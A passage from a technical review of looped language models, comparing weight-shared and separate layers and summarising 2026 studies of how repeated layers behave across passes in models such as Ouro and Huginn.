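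Separate layers also did better than looped ones in other comparisons. *CHASE* (2026) reports that 24 separate layers achieve lower perplexity than looped models with the same effective depth, both in transformers and in Mamba-2, another type of network. Ekbote and colleagues found that doubling the number of separate layers works better than looping for about the same compute. But looping did better when the alternative was training on more text. Among models of equal size, those that ran their layers twice and trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given score with less compute than those that ran them once and trained on 160.

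Separate weights are therefore valuable, but this doesn't prove that layers need to perform different operations, because separate weights also give the model more room to store facts. According to *LoopMTP* (2026), the number of distinct parameters determines how many facts a looped model can store, however many passes it makes. Schwethelm and colleagues likewise cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse on tests of knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. We would expect this if layers performed similar operations with different stored content.

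At least part of the disadvantage of sharing layers comes from how the loop is designed and trained. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ from 0.46 to 0.65 by giving the model several parallel residual streams between passes. When they used a common shortcut that trains only the last few passes directly, φ fell to 0.38.

### Small differences between passes

Ekbote and colleagues tested a compromise between full sharing and separate layers. On pass number p, each weight matrix is

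W_p = W + B_p A_p

Every pass uses the same W, but each pass p has its own narrow matrices, B_p and A_p. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, a correction of width 8 adds 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

These corrections hardly helped with two passes but clearly helped with four and eight. In models with 300 million parameters, they added 1.1% to 4.3% to the parameter count, while doubling the depth added 51.4%. A model with twice the depth still performed better at about the same compute. Small adjustments can make up for some of what sharing loses, which suggests that separate layers differ partly in degree.

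A model can repeat three layers in the order 1-2-3-1-2-3 or 1-1-2-2-3-3. If neighbouring layers did almost the same work, the second order should be better, because it gives neighbours the same weights. In models with 100 or 200 million parameters and two passes, the second order was sometimes competitive. In larger models, repeating the whole stack or its middle section worked better. Models seem to benefit from having different layers next to each other, even when they reuse those layers later.

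### Does a shared layer change its behaviour from pass to pass?

In an ordinary transformer, when a new stage begins at layer 20, the cause could be that layer's weights or what earlier layers have done to its input. Looped models can separate these explanations because a layer has the same weights on every pass, so any change in its behaviour must come from its input. If one block moved through all four stages over successive passes, the stages wouldn't require different kinds of layers.

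Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four looped models, mostly on maths problems. To describe a layer's attention, they averaged over positions i the quantity

H(a_i) / log i

where a_i are the attention weights of token i, and H is their entropy. The score is 0 if a token attends to only one token and 1 if it attends equally to itself and everything before it.

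In most of the looped models, each pass went through a whole sequence of stages, and each layer quickly settled into its own part of that sequence. In Ouro, a model trained with loops from the start, the attention scores within each pass resemble those of the ordinary Llama models over their full depth. A looped Parcae model matches a control of the same design that Blayney and colleagues trained with just one pass. In a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop its middle layers, the separate layers at each end handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats those in between. The stages therefore depend more on a layer's weights than on the number of the pass, which is evidence that layers within a block do different things.

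Some of this consistency is unavoidable. In three of the four models, the stream soon returns to almost the same state after every pass. From then on, each layer receives nearly the same input and must produce nearly the same output, so only the early passes test whether its role is fixed. Ouro provides better evidence because its stream keeps changing. Over eight passes, each layer's attention was still most similar to its own attention on other passes.

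A repeated layer's behaviour still depends on its input, which is the only thing that differs from one pass to the next. In Huginn, a model that repeats four layers, a probe for the answers to science questions improved over about ten passes before levelling off, so the same weights gradually built up information. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for many more passes than in training, its layers drifted away from their usual behaviour. They also tested small models that differed in how strongly each pass preserved the previous state. Beyond the trained number of passes, the stages stayed the same when preservation was weak but drifted when it was full.

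In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) read out concepts at each depth of two models and found different patterns. A larger version of Ouro builds up readable concepts in the middle of its 48 layers, turns them into next-token predictions at the end, and starts again on each of its four passes. In Huginn, the amount of readable content stays almost level over 16 passes, until the model reaches its separate final layers. Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's pattern largely to training, because Ouro learned to make a prediction after every pass, while Huginn learned to make one only after the last.

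Looping also makes compensation easy to see. When Wang and Reid removed a concept from Ouro's stream in one pass, the next pass tended to reconstruct it. To remove the concept's effect, they had to remove it in every remaining pass as well. In Huginn, a removal affected only about two passes, because the model receives its original input again on each pass and recomputes the concept from it. So in either model, removing a concept only in an early pass could make it look unimportant.
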